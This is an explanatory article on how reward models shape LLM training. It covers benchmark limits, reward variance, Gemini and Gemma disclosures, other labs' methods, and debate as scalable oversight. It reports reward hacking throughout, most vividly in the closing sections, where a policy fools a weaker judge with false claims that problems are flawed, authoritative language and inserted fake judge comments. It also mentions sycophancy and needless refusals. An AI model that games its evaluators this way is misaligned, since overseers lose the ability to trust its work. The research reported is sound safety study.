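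| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Trained on English data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The policy scored 62.4 before training. The reward model that led on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three trained policies, possibly because length and formatting affected its scores the least. RM-Bench rewards that resistance, but the LLM judge in Arena Hard may not. Each policy also trained on the prompts from its own reward model's data, so the prompts may explain part of the difference.

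Generative reward models have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two that scored about equally on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. When a policy was trained on each, the reward rose steadily for both, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall, but susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

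### When a perfect ranking gives almost no gradient

Accuracy depends only on which answer the reward model scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that policy-gradient training also depends on how much higher that score is.

Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and A is better. The average reward is p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B). Its slope with respect to the log-odds of A, which is what training adjusts, is

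p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B)).

The variance of the reward is p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))², so a small gap makes both small. Here are two reward models that rank the answers correctly, with the policy starting at p = 0.5:

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0 | 0.98 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 0.005 |
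| Probability of A after equal training | 90% | 52% |

Both reward models would get a perfect score on a benchmark, and both would make best-of-n choose A. But without a KL penalty, training with the second takes 50 times as long to move the policy to any given probability of A. With a penalty of β = 0.05, even unlimited training with the second would raise the probability of A only to 60 percent, because the optimal odds are e^(0.02/0.05), or about 1.5 to 1.

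Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this example, but it may not work with more answers. Suppose both reward models give −1 to a nonsensical answer C, which the policy almost never writes. Both models' scores now have the same range, but nearly all of the narrow model's range separates C from the other answers. Multiplying its scores by 50 would make the penalty for C enormous.

Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training for language models in general. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as one over the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes that minimum ten times longer. This holds whether improvement is measured by the true reward or by the reward model's score.

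They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with another reward model as the gold standard. One proxy ranked answers exactly as the gold model did, so its accuracy was 100 percent, but its scores were close together, with a reward variance of 0.11. Another proxy ranked only 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the less accurate proxy raised the gold reward much faster. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on a proxy also worked better than training on the gold reward, whose variance was 0.26.

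After one pass through the training data, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the inclusion of a perfectly accurate but deliberately handicapped model. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where training on an inaccurate proxy stops increasing gold reward sooner and can start to reduce it.

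### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write. Suppose one reward model scores clear essays higher than garbled ones but gives all clear essays about the same score, while another distinguishes good arguments from bad ones, but only in clear essays. The first model suits a weak policy that often writes garbled text. A strong policy that always writes clearly would learn almost nothing from the first model and needs the second.

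Razin and colleagues proved that such reversals can happen, then trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, so no single leaderboard ranking can be right for every policy.

Measuring the variance takes only some sampled answers and their scores. It can show that a particular policy will learn slowly from a reward model, but not that the reward model favours the right answers. In those experiments, training on the reward model with the highest variance raised that reward model's own score the most for every policy. But that reward model was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

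### Errors that matter more than others

Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt score 3 on average, and the reward model gives 1 to a good answer and 2 to a bad one. The ranking is wrong, but training will usually make both answers less likely, so the error doesn't reinforce the bad one.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that some reward model errors speed up learning. For example, a policy might give an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is then −0.44. In a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, each weight changes at a rate of probability × (reward − average). That rate is 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one, so the policy quickly comes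 to favour the mediocre answer and can get stuck on it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer's weight increases.

The team therefore proposed a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with the gains, and some correlations were negative.

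### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

A benchmark tests only for the errors its makers thought to include. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to look for others.

To find good answers that score badly, the search starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, it considers only the policy's most likely tokens and picks one that lowers the reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score well, it uses a policy trained on flipped labels and picks tokens that raise the reward. If a new good answer scores below the original bad one, or a new bad answer scores above the original good one, the pair is added to the training data with the correct label.

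The search covers only the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these pairs most influence what it learns. The search added about 10 percent to the training data. The retrained reward models, built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were on average less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. On unaltered test pairs, the Mistral model's accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. These drops could be due to chance, because each dataset had 512 test pairs.

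REFORM assumes that a policy trained to write good answers has written one. If the answer is bad and the reward model rightly gives it a low score, training on the "correction" introduces a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang used the new pairs without human checks, though they suggest adding them. An error found by a search like this proves that the reward model has a weakness, but even if the search finds nothing, a policy with millions of attempts may still find one. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their method can find every failure.

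### Looking inside the reward model

Another approach is to inspect a reward model's internal features, as *HARVE* does to find and remove the directions linked to reward hacking. To make its test pairs, which mostly concern law, policy and compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. A good average could hide a severe failure on one type of flaw. A 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the good answer in 74 percent of all pairs, but in only 21 percent of those where the flaw was missing caveats.

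Each direction, v, is an average over only the pairs that fool the reward model. If w stands for the last layer's weights, the product w·v measures how much the score rises as an answer moves in that direction. Editing the weights changes this to

(1 − α) × w·v,

where α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1, moving along v no longer affects the score. The team chose values from 1.1 to 2.5 for the eight reward models, so the edited models penalise the feature they used to reward. If w·v is 0.8 and α is 1.25, the new value is −0.2.

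The edit raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by an average of 21 percentage points on the types of flaw it targeted. It also added 2.4 points on RM-Bench, but that gain is less convincing because the team had used RM-Bench to choose α. The directions overlapped with a general direction for polished, elaborate writing, but removing only that general direction didn't help, so a preference for style alone doesn't explain these reward models' errors.

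This kind of inspection requires access to the network's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It can confirm that a reward model no longer rewards a known direction, but it can't rule out other rewarded directions that the test pairs didn't expose. The team also didn't train a policy on the edited reward models, so we don't know whether the edits would hold up when training could lead the policy to exploit new errors.

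## What part do reward models play in training Gemini and other frontier models?

Google keeps Gemini's reward models private, so outsiders can't test them and have to rely on Google's own documents. Google has trained reward models on human preferences since the first Gemini in December 2023. By 2025 it was also using automatic checks and language models prompted to grade answers. It hasn't published how much each source of reward contributes.

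### The first Gemini

Google revised its technical report *Gemini* (2023) after release, and the versions describe different parts of the process. The original describes a "multi-headed" reward model, which usually means one network with several outputs. Google trained it using a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, but didn't publish the weights, which determine how far a more helpful answer can make up for being less safe.

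The team also found it critical to balance the reward model's training data between refusals and helpful answers. If refusals won most of the comparisons about medicines, for example, the reward model could learn to reward refusing any question about a medicine, even one about how to store it. The team chose its data mixtures by testing them on smaller models, and the results carried over well to larger ones.

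The revised version sets out four stages:

1. Google gathered prompts from vendors, licensed sources and synthetic methods, covering both single questions and longer conversations.
2. It fine-tuned the model on answers written by experts or by a model, some of which people had revised.
3. It sampled several answers to each prompt, had people compare or rate them, and trained a reward model on this feedback.
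4. It trained the policy against the reward model.

This is essentially the InstructGPT pipeline. The usefulness of the human feedback depended heavily on which prompts the team chose and how it sampled answers. The last two stages formed a loop, in which reinforcement learning "continually pushes the boundaries" of the reward model while the team improves it with new data. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this approach, called iterated RLHF, in 2019. Google didn't give the number of rounds or comparisons, or the size of the reward model.

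One result comes close to isolating what RLHF added. People compared answers about images from two versions of Gemini Pro, one trained with fine-tuning and RLHF and the other with fine-tuning alone. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, they preferred the version with RLHF by 0.223, with a margin of error of 0.06. For comparison, moving from Gemini Pro to the larger Ultra improved coding answers by 0.13 on the same scale, though with different prompts. So RLHF made a real difference to the image answers, but the result doesn't show how much of that difference depended on the quality of the reward model.

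Most of the other results measure the combined effect of several changes. On fact-seeking questions, targeted fine-tuning and RLHF together reduced Gemini Pro's rate of inaccurate answers from 7.9 to 3.4 percent. They also increased the share of unanswerable questions on which the model hedged from zero to about 69 percent. Google didn't report separate figures for the two methods.

### A reward model and a critic

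By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google had increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning and shifted its focus towards "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". It didn't define the second term, which probably covers generative reward models, LLM judges or both.

Google also used Gemini to help control the quality of data for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. This is cheaper than having people check everything, but it could pass on Gemini's preferences, for example if Gemini tends to discard comparisons in which people preferred an answer it rates lower.

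The safety section of *Gemini 2.5* is more specific. Google calls its method reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and the reward combines two scores:

| | Data Reward Model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A reward model trained on human preferences | A language model prompted to grade answers |
| Where its standards come from | People's comparisons of sampled answers | A rubric written in advance |
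| How developers change them | Collect new comparisons and retrain it | Edit the rubric |

If Gemini starts to lecture people who ask harmless questions, a developer can add a criterion to the critic's rubric and test it on stored answers the same day. The reward model takes longer to change, but it can pick up preferences that nobody has thought to write down. A policy that exploits a gap in the rubric may still get a low score from the reward model, provided the critic and the reward model don't share the error. How much protection this gives also depends on the weight given to each score, which Google didn't publish.

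Google had trouble balancing safety with helpfulness. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7 percent fewer policy violations in English text than its Gemini 1.5 counterpart, but its helpfulness score was 13.2 percent lower, and the 2.0 models refused many kinds of harmless requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google focused on reducing those refusals. The new model had 8.2 percent fewer violations than the 1.5 model and scored 13.6 percent higher on helpfulness. Violations on prompts with images rose by 6.4 percent, although Google's reviewers found none of them egregious.

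Language-model judges also help find the prompts on which Gemini fails. Google prompts Gemini models to act as attackers, which try to get unsafe or unhelpful answers out of the model under test. Judges score each attempt, and the attackers use the scores as a reward to improve their attacks. This produces thousands of informative examples an hour, which Google uses to build new training and evaluation sets. A judge that misses a type of harm can therefore leave a gap in the training data as well as in the reward.

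### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published less about rewards for the next generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data and reinforcement learning data among the material for post-training (all training after pretraining). It also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" as a safety measure, but doesn't explain it further. Gemini 3 Pro isn't a modified version of an earlier model, so Google evidently chose the method again.

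The reinforcement learning for Gemini 3 Pro could use multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* listed the same kinds of data a few months earlier, along with "novel" training techniques. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, so theorem proving suggests verifiable rewards, but neither that card nor Gemini 3 Pro's specifies the reward.

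The Gemini 3 Pro model card also lists people's interactions with Google's models as training data, subject to Google's terms and users' settings. Google doesn't specify whether users' ratings feed into a reward. This matters because OpenAI believes that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make a GPT-4o update more sycophantic.

Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data still lists the same broad types, which are instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data, but gives no amounts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies and approach to evaluation.

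Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its section on model training takes up about one page. A separate section assesses the model for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a task without achieving its purpose, and it is called reward hacking when it happens in training. The company's *Model cards* index dates the latest version of the accompanying card to 13 October.

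In its accounts of post-training from Gemini 1 to Gemini 3 Pro, Google leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the reward models:

- their size, and whether they give a score directly or reason first
- how many comparisons they learned from, and how often raters agreed
- the strength of any KL penalty
- the weights on the different rewards
- how much of the training used learned rewards and how much used automatic checks
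- how far the policies over-optimised, and how Google decided when to stop

Some gaps in Google's disclosures are more basic. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". This is partly because Google introduces its methods with "for example", so readers can't tell whether the list is complete.

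### What the Gemma reports add

Google gives more detail about Gemma, its family of smaller open models, which it designs alongside Gemini.

| Model | Report | Source of reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | March 2024 | A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on human preference pairs |
| Gemma 2 | August 2024 | A reward model about ten times the size of the policy, trained on English preference data |
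| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Weight-averaged reward models, results of running code, known answers to maths problems |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 | Not listed, but the approach to post-training is "similar" to Gemma 3's |

*Gemma* (2024) describes its Bradley-Terry reward function as similar to Gemini's, which suggests that the first Gemini reward model was also of this kind. To choose training settings and limit reward hacking, the Gemma team had a large language model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models. The large model served the same purpose as the gold reward in experiments on over-optimisation, but it would miss any bad answers that it and the reward model both rated highly.

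For *Gemma 2* (2024), the team replaced the reward model with one "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and focused it more on multi-turn conversations. Gemma 2 comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so a reward model for the middle size would have had roughly 90 billion. A reward model that large is practical because it runs only during training, while the policy has to run on users' own hardware. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, though they tested nothing above 3 billion parameters.

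Later evidence on reward model size was mixed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, in PPO runs. The larger one produced better policies on mathematics, science and coding tests, but the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, which tests more general helpfulness in Chinese. A possible explanation is that larger reward models fit more of the noise in preference data. If so, Gemma 2's larger reward model may have helped least with conversation, the ability it was meant to improve. However, the comparison used different models and data from Gemma 2's, and *Gemma 2* includes no test of the change.

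*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does name weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback. It cites the WARM paper by Ramé and colleagues and describes the training as based on "improved versions" of three methods from Google's research:

- WARM averages the weights of several reward models.
- WARP averages the weights of several policies.
- *BOND* (2024), short for best-of-n distillation, trains the policy to give the kind of answer that best-of-n sampling would have picked, so that it needs only one draw.

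All three follow from work on over-optimisation and its harms. Their use in Gemma 3 is good evidence that Google found them practical, but weaker evidence that they work better than the alternatives, because the team published no comparison and didn't explain the improvements. Google's descriptions of Gemini's post-training don't mention weight averaging, so Gemini may or may not use it.

Gemma 3 was also trained to imitate a larger, instruction-tuned model. If reward models shaped that model's answers, their biases could reach Gemma 3, even if Gemma 3's own reward models didn't share them.

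Gemma 4 adds a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the instruction-tuning section of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't list any rewards. A separate Google data summary confirms that Gemma 4's post-training used human-preference data and reinforcement learning data. Google therefore probably kept some form of reward model, but the summary doesn't show that it kept the weight averaging.

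### How much credit the reward model deserves

Google's headline results compare whole generations of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, which is equivalent to winning about 67 percent of direct comparisons. *Gemini 2.5* credits its gains to a combination of better data, more computing power, algorithm changes and a wider range of training tasks. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and no experiment in the report changes only the reward.

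The same is true of Gemma. Gemma 3's largest version scored 89.0 percent on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 55.6 percent for the largest Gemma 2 model. The new maths rewards may well have helped, but the pretraining data and the teacher also changed, and the experiments in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that isolate single changes cover matters such as architecture and memory use, not the rewards.

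A more direct test suggests that reinforcement learning had little to do with Gemini's scores on safety benchmarks. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, with Gemini's usual mixture of examples. These models and the released versions had "remarkably similar" scores on several safety benchmarks, which the team hadn't expected.

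So reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback probably isn't what makes these models do well on those benchmarks, but it could still matter for behaviour the benchmarks don't measure. It might also stop the model from becoming less safe while other rewards train it to solve problems and use tools, since the released models went through that training and scored about the same. Judges can also influence the fine-tuning examples. For the first Gemini, a language model working from Google's content policies revised answers and chose between candidates before fine-tuning.

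### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided reward models for reasoning

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) first trained a model called R1-Zero without a learned reward, using only rewards from simple programs. The programs compared its final answers to maths problems with the known ones, ran its code against tests, and checked that it had marked off its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent.

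DeepSeek said it didn't use a neural reward model because the policy might learn to exploit it during a long training run, and retraining the reward model to keep up would take more computing power and complicate the process. The team also tried process reward models, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was correct, and these models also led to reward hacking.

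A reward model's small error rate matters a lot on hard problems, because most of the solutions it judges are wrong. As a rough example, suppose a policy solves 5 percent of the problems, and the reward model classifies both right and wrong solutions correctly 95 percent of the time. It approves 95 percent of the right solutions and 5 percent of the wrong ones, which each come to 4.75 percent of the total. Half of the rewarded solutions are therefore wrong, even before the policy has learned to exploit any errors, whereas an exact check would reward only the right ones.

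JetBrains, which makes programming tools, made the same decision for its Mellum 2 model. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every training prompt had an answer that a program could check, so the team didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

DeepSeek couldn't rely on automatic checks alone for the final R1 model, which also had to write, hold conversations and decline harmful requests. It kept the checks for reasoning tasks and added two reward models for everything else. One scored the helpfulness of the final answer only, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The other scored the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning.

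DeepSeek explained how it trained these reward models in the expanded version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by another DeepSeek model, so this part of the training was RLAIF. The labelling model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that winning and losing answers were similar in length overall. It trained the harmlessness model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

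DeepSeek found that training longer on the preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used a form of early stopping and applied them for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

### Where automatic checks run out

With verifiable rewards, the policy learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong, because all the answers get the same reward and none beats the group average. R1-Zero's training drew 16 answers per problem. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one is right 56 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance, that falls to 1.6 percent, so nearly all the computing power spent on such problems is wasted. A reward model could still score the more promising wrong answers higher, if it can identify them.

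A check can also reward flawed work. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass its tests but fail on other inputs. A policy can learn to exploit these errors in the reward, just as it can exploit a reward model's errors. Errors in a test are easier to fix, because developers can find them by reading the test, but nobody can find a reward model's mistakes by reading its weights.

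Many requests have no correct answer that a program can check, such as writing a condolence letter in the right tone or giving career advice that suits the person asking. For businesses adapting Gemini to their own needs, Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends preference pairs for subjective tastes that are hard to capture with specific labels. *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* recommends reinforcement learning where known answers aren't readily available or human preferences are crucial. Both documents describe products for customers, so they don't show how Google trains Gemini itself.

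Safety is difficult for a related reason, because the right answer depends on how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Microsoft AI (2026) called balancing refusal and compliance a key technical challenge in developing its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The company trained the model for helpfulness and safety in the same reinforcement learning process as its other abilities.

### How NVIDIA and Moonshot reward open-ended answers

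NVIDIA publishes much more about its training than Google does. Its report on Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from December 2025, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, followed by RLHF with a generative reward model. The reward model compares two answers at a time, scoring each for helpfulness and indicating which is better.

Comparing every pair of answers takes much more compute as the group grows. NVIDIA sampled 16 answers to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. To avoid judging them all, it arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which neighbours it gets, though this adds mostly random noise. NVIDIA also adjusted the rewards for length so that the policy wouldn't gain simply by writing more.

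Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had its model judge its own answers to open-ended prompts. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against rubrics. Some criteria, such as clarity, describe good answers in general. Others are meant to block known tricks that could win over a judge without helping the user. For example, an answer mustn't open by praising the user's question or explain why it is a good answer.

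A model that grades its own work could reinforce its existing preferences. Moonshot tried to prevent this by continually retraining the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards, where the right verdict is known. The retraining is meant to make the critic better at judging essays too. This is plausible, but skill at spotting wrong answers may not carry over to matters of taste. Moonshot acknowledged that its criteria may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous.

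To check whether answers followed instructions, Moonshot used programs for requirements such as length or format, and a language model for those that needed interpretation. Moonshot also checked answers for false claims that an instruction had been followed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the goblins confirm that it trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. Its research papers describe some of the rewards for safety. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes one used for the o-series reasoning models, in which the judge was a language model that was given the relevant safety policies. The judge saw the answer from the model being trained but not its reasoning. If the reward had depended on the reasoning, the model could have learned to write reasoning that looked good to the judge, which would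 make the reasoning less useful for detecting deception.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it combined safety and helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that multiplies the two scores, each between 0 and 1. The table compares this with an equally weighted sum for three possible answers to a risky question, with illustrative scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
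|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Safe general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both methods rank the answers in the same order here, but the average scores the dangerous answer almost as high as the refusal, while the product scores it zero. Under the product, any answer with a safety score of zero gets zero overall, however helpful it is. The product still depends on the safety score being right. If the reward model gave the full instructions 0.11 for safety instead of 0, they would outscore the refusal under either method.

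Anthropic's best-known contribution is the use of AI feedback to train models to be harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model write pairs of answers to harmful prompts. A second model, rather than human labellers, then picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle written by people. The team trained a single reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, on these labels and human labels for helpfulness.

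Anthropic still uses written principles in this way. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. It hasn't said what share of Claude's training depends on those rankings. These publications by OpenAI and Anthropic describe individual methods, and even together they don't describe the full training process for any current model.

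xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is briefer still, but it names the same mixture of human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by models.

### Which reward for which task

Developers generally use an automatic check where one exists and a learned judge otherwise. The examples below are models whose developers have described the reward in question.

| Type of task | Usual source of reward | Examples | Main weakness |
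|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with a known answer | Match with that answer | Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Faulty reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Programming | Results of running the code | Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Tests can miss errors |
| Instructions about length or format | A program | Kimi K2 | Covers only what a program can measure |
| General helpfulness | A reward model trained on preferences | Gemma 1 to 3, DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron 3 Nano | Can reward style over substance |
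| Open-ended writing | A language model with a rubric | Kimi K2 | The judge may favour its own tastes |
| Safety | A reward model, a judge with written policies, or both | Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o-series, Claude | Can reward needless refusals |

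## Can a weaker judge train a stronger model?

A learned judge can only reward quality that it can detect. If a policy can solve problems that its judge can't, the judge may score a wrong solution that reads well as highly as a correct one. Training then makes the policy more persuasive without making it more accurate.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton predict that developers will commonly use their current models to grade the next generation. Many tasks have no automatic check, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time.

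### Models that help people to judge

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind paper, proposed giving the judge help. In their scheme, recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help people to evaluate models on harder ones:

1. People train a model on a task whose results they can judge unaided.
2. That model helps them judge the results of a harder task, and they train a second model on those judgements.
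3. The second model helps with the judgements for a third, and so on.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take far too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and most educated people could do them.

The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. The theory of computation offers some support. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. The assumption can fail for a bare yes-or-no answer, which may be as hard to check as to find. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

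Errors could also build up. If each round's judgements were 95 percent as reliable as the previous round's, after ten rounds they would be about 60 percent as reliable as at the start. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow like this or whether helpers trained to look for them could keep them small. The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a novel's ending follows from its plot, the model writing the novel can neglect this.

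### An opponent instead of a helper

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in the same year. Two models argue in front of a judge, and whatever one gains the other loses. The judge may be unable to check a long proof, but if the opponent points out a false step, the judge has to check only that step. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than true ones, which would make telling the truth the easiest way to win.

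Most early experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge choose the right answer, without training the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind the blog post, describe the results as mixed. In reading-comprehension tests, short debates between people didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, debates between skilled people helped but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't.

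*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on reading comprehension. The training assigned each debater an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. The experiment could therefore show that debate made the judge more accurate, but not that debate taught a model to give better answers.

### Training Gemini with a critic

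Kenton and colleagues tested this directly by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

The problems had known answers, which the team withheld from the judge and from debate training and used to measure what was happening. They compared three sources of reward:

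- The judge alone read the policy's solution and decided whether its final answer was correct.
- In debate, a critic read the solution and argued against it, and the judge saw both texts.
- A verifiable reward showed roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

One policy played both solver and critic, with different prompts, and could reason privately before writing what the judge would see. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the remainder. If six of the eight accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

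After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a determined defence attorney, who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver has to write correct solutions to withstand its criticism.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
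| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or about 45 percent of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because the upper figure comes from one run. If that run had peaked a point higher or lower, the share would be 37 or 57 percent. The team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but acknowledged that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

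### Why a steady judge matters more than the peak

The methods differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that is slightly more accurate but only briefly.

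Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are no better than chance. Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct both before and after the policy learns to exploit the judge:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 9 | 27 |
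| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Extra reward for being correct | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The average reward rises by a third even though the policy is no better at maths. The extra reward for being correct is the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones. Once this difference has fallen from 0.60 to 0.09, training hardly favours correct solutions, and further gains in reward have to come mostly from persuasion.

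In the real runs with the judge alone, the correlation fell steadily. The policy learned to declare problems flawed, use authoritative language and insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same set of tricks.

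The policy's ability to exploit the judge also generalised to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. With the verifiable reward, the policy scored much better on its training problems than on held-out ones, but the difference was small with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with some. If so, a policy could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others.

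Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the policy write in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding a critic creates a second way to fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejects everything gives correct and wrong solutions the same reward, so it is no more useful than one that accepts everything.

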